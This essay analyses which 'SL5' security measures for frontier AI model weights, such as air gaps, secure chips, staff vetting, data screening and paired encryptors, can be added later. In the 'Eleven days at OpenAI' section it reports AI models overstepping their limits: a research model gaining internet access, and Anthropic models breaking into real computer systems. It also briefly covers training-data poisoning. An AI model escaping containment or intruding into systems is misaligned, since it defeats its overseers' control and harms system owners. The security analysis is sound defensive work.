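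Firmware can supply some of this where the circuits exist, as on the Huawei chip. It can also restrict what signed programs do. An attacker might combine several permitted operations to copy out part of a model. One of the draft's suggestions is to run only large, fused programs that someone has checked for leaks as a whole. A laboratory could do that without the chip maker's help, though it would make the software harder to write.

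### People and suppliers

Staff at an SL5 site would fall into five grades of sensitivity. Everyone would fill in a private version of the form that US officials complete for a security clearance, and people in the top grades and their referees would also be interviewed. Only people in the top grade could enter a red zone without an escort, and even they could not go in alone. The company would rescreen them every 13 months.

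A laboratory can start vetting and monitoring its staff at any time without altering its buildings, though developing the capability takes a long time. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories have begun recruiting people with this expertise. But a private employer doesn't have access to all the information a government does. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a nation-state, and suggest that laboratories may need classified contracts or new laws. They also list California among the states whose privacy rules may limit monitoring, which matters for an office in San Francisco.

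Under the draft, laboratories would keep an inventory of hardware suppliers, test for counterfeits and inspect samples of chips before accepting them. Laboratories can start these checks with the next delivery, but the checks offer little protection against a back door added during design or manufacture.

Data needs checking as well, since an attacker could plant text that makes a model misbehave after training on it. All outside data would wait in a separate area for automatic screening, and people would review anything suspicious. The area is easy to build, but building it early won't solve the harder problem of screening, because the best available methods are, according to the draft, insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

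### What can wait

The following table is an attempt to sort Thiergart and colleagues' requirements by how late a laboratory could start on them, based on what each requirement changes. Thiergart and colleagues don't sort them this way. The second column lists what a programme to defend against criminals and insiders would need anyway.

| Area | Part of an SL3 programme | Can be added to a running site | Has to be settled in advance |
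|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Monitoring, few routes to the weights | Disconnection, encryptors, outbound limit | Enough power and space to train in one building, protected cable routes |
| Software near the weights | Few copies, controlled access | Signed code only, no interactive coding | Research tools that work with little output |
| Building | Locks, guards, alarms | Interlocking doors, perhaps shielded racks | Continuous barrier, radio shielding, power conditioning |
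| Accelerators | Security features already on sale | Firmware changes, where circuits allow | Key storage, memory control, encrypted links, tamper protection |
| Staff | Background checks, insider monitoring | Deeper vetting, escorts, two-person rule | Nothing physical, but possibly new laws |
| Suppliers and data | Supplier records, basic checks | Inspections, waiting area for data | Trusted chip manufacture, reliable screening |

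AI laboratories can add many of the requirements later. They can also reuse their SL3 work, since they need the same access records and insider programme at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls that many American organisations already follow, so a company that organises its SL3 work around the catalogue can keep much of the paperwork too.

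Work done for SL3 would probably cover only a small share of the cost of SL5. The draft contains no budget, but Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, and an SL3 programme builds none of the shielding or chips that SL5 requires.

The rule that each enclave must stay in one building could be the most expensive. Enclaves in different places may not have a direct network connection, and anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Two sites that train one model together normally exchange updates throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending disks once a day for one kind of training, but call the idea speculative. A company with chips spread over several regions might therefore own enough computing power for its next model but be unable to train it at SL5.

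### Eleven days at OpenAI

OpenAI very quickly made one change that looks like an SL5 requirement. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A laboratory can evidently change its network at short notice when it is worried enough to stop work.

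This is some way from an air gap. OpenAI cut off what a model can reach during training, but an air gap also removes the paths by which outside people and machines could reach the training systems, such as remote logins, software updates and connections to other company networks. A hacker who has taken over an administrator's laptop could use those paths even if the model has no internet access. To keep that hacker out, a laboratory has to move the administrators, their tools and their data inside the gap, and then find another way to serve customers.

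The evidence behind the two also differs, because it is easier to verify that a cable is missing than that a setting is correct. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment. Such tests can find a hole but, as Rushby said of penetration testing, can't show that none remain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, discovered the same summer, in which its models broke into real computer systems because of a wrong setting in another company's test environment. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic noticed them only when events at OpenAI prompted it to check old records.

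So the claim that SL5 "cannot be retrofitted on short notice" is about right for buildings and chips, but too broad if it includes the network. The claim is still partly untested for buildings. Nevo wants the government to study whether any existing commercial or government site could be upgraded, which suggests that nobody knows yet.

A laboratory can also avoid upgrading by moving the model. The weights in the example above fit on one disk, so they are easier to move than most installed bases. If the laboratory discovers that a finished model is more dangerous than it expected, it can carry the weights to a secure site and delete the other copies. Nevo proposes small pilot sites that could run models but not train them, partly to serve as emergency shelters. The move would come too late if someone had copied the weights during training, and a small site could run only a fraction of the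 laboratory's usual number of copies. But using a small site would cost far less than waiting for a full-scale one, and builders would learn from it what the large sites need.

### What to ask of laboratories first

One option is to agree on a common SL3 standard before attempting more. The laboratories nearly meet SL3 already, most of the work carries over to higher levels, and a hard-to-reach SL5 target does not protect against the criminals who are attacking now. A shared standard would also let insurers, customers and regulators compare companies. The danger, as "C2 by '92" illustrates, is that once everyone has the approved rating, nobody has to pay for the next one. An SL3 standard could reduce that risk by including the few cheap preparations that SL5 depends on, such as telling chip makers now which features the next generation needs.

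The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to prepare now and decide later. Nevo similarly argues that having the tools ready doesn't slow anyone down until they use them. The task force wants to hurry because OpenAI has said it expects automated AI researchers by 2028. By then, stolen weights would give a rival a research workforce as well as a product. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force predicts that, on the present course, automated research will probably arrive before SL5.

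Security that can be added later may still be cheaper to build in from the start. Suppose that shielding adds $200 million to the cost of a new site during construction. Adding it later costs $600 million and stops $10 billion worth of chips for six months. If the chips last five years, the stoppage wastes another $1 billion. The later upgrade then costs $1.6 billion, so building the shielding in is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 12.5% (200/1,600). These numbers are invented and leave out the loss if a spy gets in while the builders are at work, but they show that idle chips can cost more than the construction work when the equipment is this expensive.

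One argument for requiring stronger security is that a laboratory may not bear the losses from a breach. Nevo points out that if a foreign state planted a back door in a model for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer. A laboratory may also fall behind if it spends heavily on security and its competitors don't. Nevo cited the companies' own plans as evidence. At the time, Google DeepMind planned to apply only SL2 to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI hadn't named a level. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require it.

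It is less clear what a law would require. Anthropic's (2026) proposed framework for regulating advanced AI classes the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, but this classification does not set a level of protection. Thiergart would rather reward companies that reach a given level, for instance with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. Exemptions would suit this problem well because they matter most to a company that is about to build, but they would be of little use if an undemanding evaluator gave the rating.

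### The productivity objection

Researchers object that they couldn't work this way, and Thiergart, who nevertheless favours SL5, lists their reasons. Government clearances take too long for the industry, and many of its best engineers aren't US citizens. Strict compartments, in which people know only what their own task requires, would slow research prohibitively. Hardly anyone wants to move to a data centre in the desert. If only one laboratory accepts these measures, a less careful competitor may build the dangerous model first.

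The draft's design addresses some of these points. Researchers can stay in a city office if it meets the standard, and they can try out unreviewed code in confined parts of the wider network. Private vetting avoids the government's queue and doesn't have to exclude foreigners, though how to screen them to the same standard is still an open question. Strict rules apply only near the weights of the most capable models, so most of a company's work could continue as before.

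Customers are harder to accommodate, since an air-gapped model can't answer questions over the internet. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a laboratory could serve a model at SL5 at all. According to the draft, though, the most valuable use of such models will increasingly be research inside the company. This has already begun. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it kept for internal use, according to thezvi. A company could move a model like that behind an air gap without losing any sales. If it later wanted to release the model, it would have to give up sales to keep the model secure, because any copy on an ordinary server could be stolen.

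Nobody seems to have measured how much the enclave rules would slow research. A laboratory could find out by having one team work under them for three months, with signed code and a capped link, in an ordinary building. The trial would need no shielding or new chips. It would also produce some of the research tools that the company would need before it could switch over in six months.

### What laboratories can buy now

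Vendors already sell several things that look like steps towards SL5. One is confidential inference, running a model under confidential computing, as WhatsApp's Private Processing does. An SL5 site would keep attestation and much of the supporting software. It would have to replace the chips, because the accelerator's protection currently depends on the server's main processor, which cheap physical attacks can defeat. A guarded building makes those attacks harder for outsiders, but SL5 also has to withstand technicians who work inside.

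A public confidential service needs a connection to the public, which an SL5 network doesn't have, so part of what customers pay for would disappear. Confidential inference is therefore a good way to protect the models that a laboratory sells, but it is less useful as preparation for protecting the models that the laboratory keeps to itself.

Audits leave no equipment behind, but a laboratory can reuse the records it collected for one auditor when it faces a stricter one. An audit's value depends on the auditor's access and independence. RAND apparently assessed Anthropic from outside. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can order an external review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August one. Even the SL5 draft lets a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings, though Thiergart and colleagues ask whether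 that certification would mean much.

Commercial testers also can't imitate a state. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter, using unpublished flaws, break-ins and real employees' passwords. HACMS ran a similar test on a small scale, in which its hired attackers started inside the helicopter's camera software. A laboratory that withstood such attacks would have better evidence of its security than a certificate provides, but only for the routes the attackers tried.

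Paired encryptors are the purchase an SL5 site is most likely to keep. An inline encryptor encrypts everything sent over a cable between two buildings. Under the NSA's "Rule of Two", an organisation can protect secret traffic with commercial products if it uses two independent layers. The draft applies this rule by placing two encryptors from different manufacturers one after the other. If an attacker has an independent one-in-ten chance of breaking each box, the chance of breaking both is one in a hundred. A laboratory can install the pair on an existing link in an ordinary building and move it later.

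The argument is weakest in assuming that the two boxes fail independently. Boxes from two companies may use the same cipher or the same method of agreeing on keys, and a mathematical advance that breaks a shared method would break both at once. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, and eight technology companies urged everyone to change to methods that should also resist quantum computers. Replacing the boxes would protect only later traffic, because, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explains, states already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it when they have the means. Buyers who want the second box to protect against such an advance should therefore choose a different method for it as well as a different manufacturer.

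The draft uses encryptors to connect offices and sites in the wider network, but not to protect the weights, which may travel between enclaves only on disks. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that several encryptors in a row could protect a long-distance line from a state. If encryptors could do this, companies might be able to train one model across several sites. Government contractors can buy a higher grade of encryptor, certified by the NSA, which a private laboratory can't get without official help.

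### The buildings already going up

Companies are choosing sites and signing contracts while the standard is still a first draft. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) gives Bloomberg's total for five large companies, which includes equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years. Fortune's October 2026 figures for four of them, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, add up to as much as $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. If full-scale SL5 sites cost $30 billion, that would be about 4% of that amount.

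Money is therefore not the main obstacle for the industry as a whole, though it could be for a single laboratory that rents its computers. Anthropic and OpenAI run many of their models in other companies' data centres. The owners of those data centres would have to pay for the shielding, which their other customers don't want. The same split between who pays and who benefits kept banks and browser makers from fixing web payments.

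Thirty-year leases also last many times longer than the chips. A company will replace its accelerators every few years anyway and can ask for more secure ones each time, so the buildings are the more likely source of lock-in. A site finished in 2027 without shielding, and with its computing power spread over several buildings, could still be in use in the 2050s.

A laboratory doesn't need to shield all its data centres. It has few models at a time that would justify SL5, and the rest of its data centres can keep serving customers at SL3 or SL4. A site large enough to train its best model, with the shell, cable routes and power in a single building, is hard to add later. Reserving such a site and sending chip makers a list of required features would commit a company to much less than SL5, but an SL3 programme gives it no reason to take either step.
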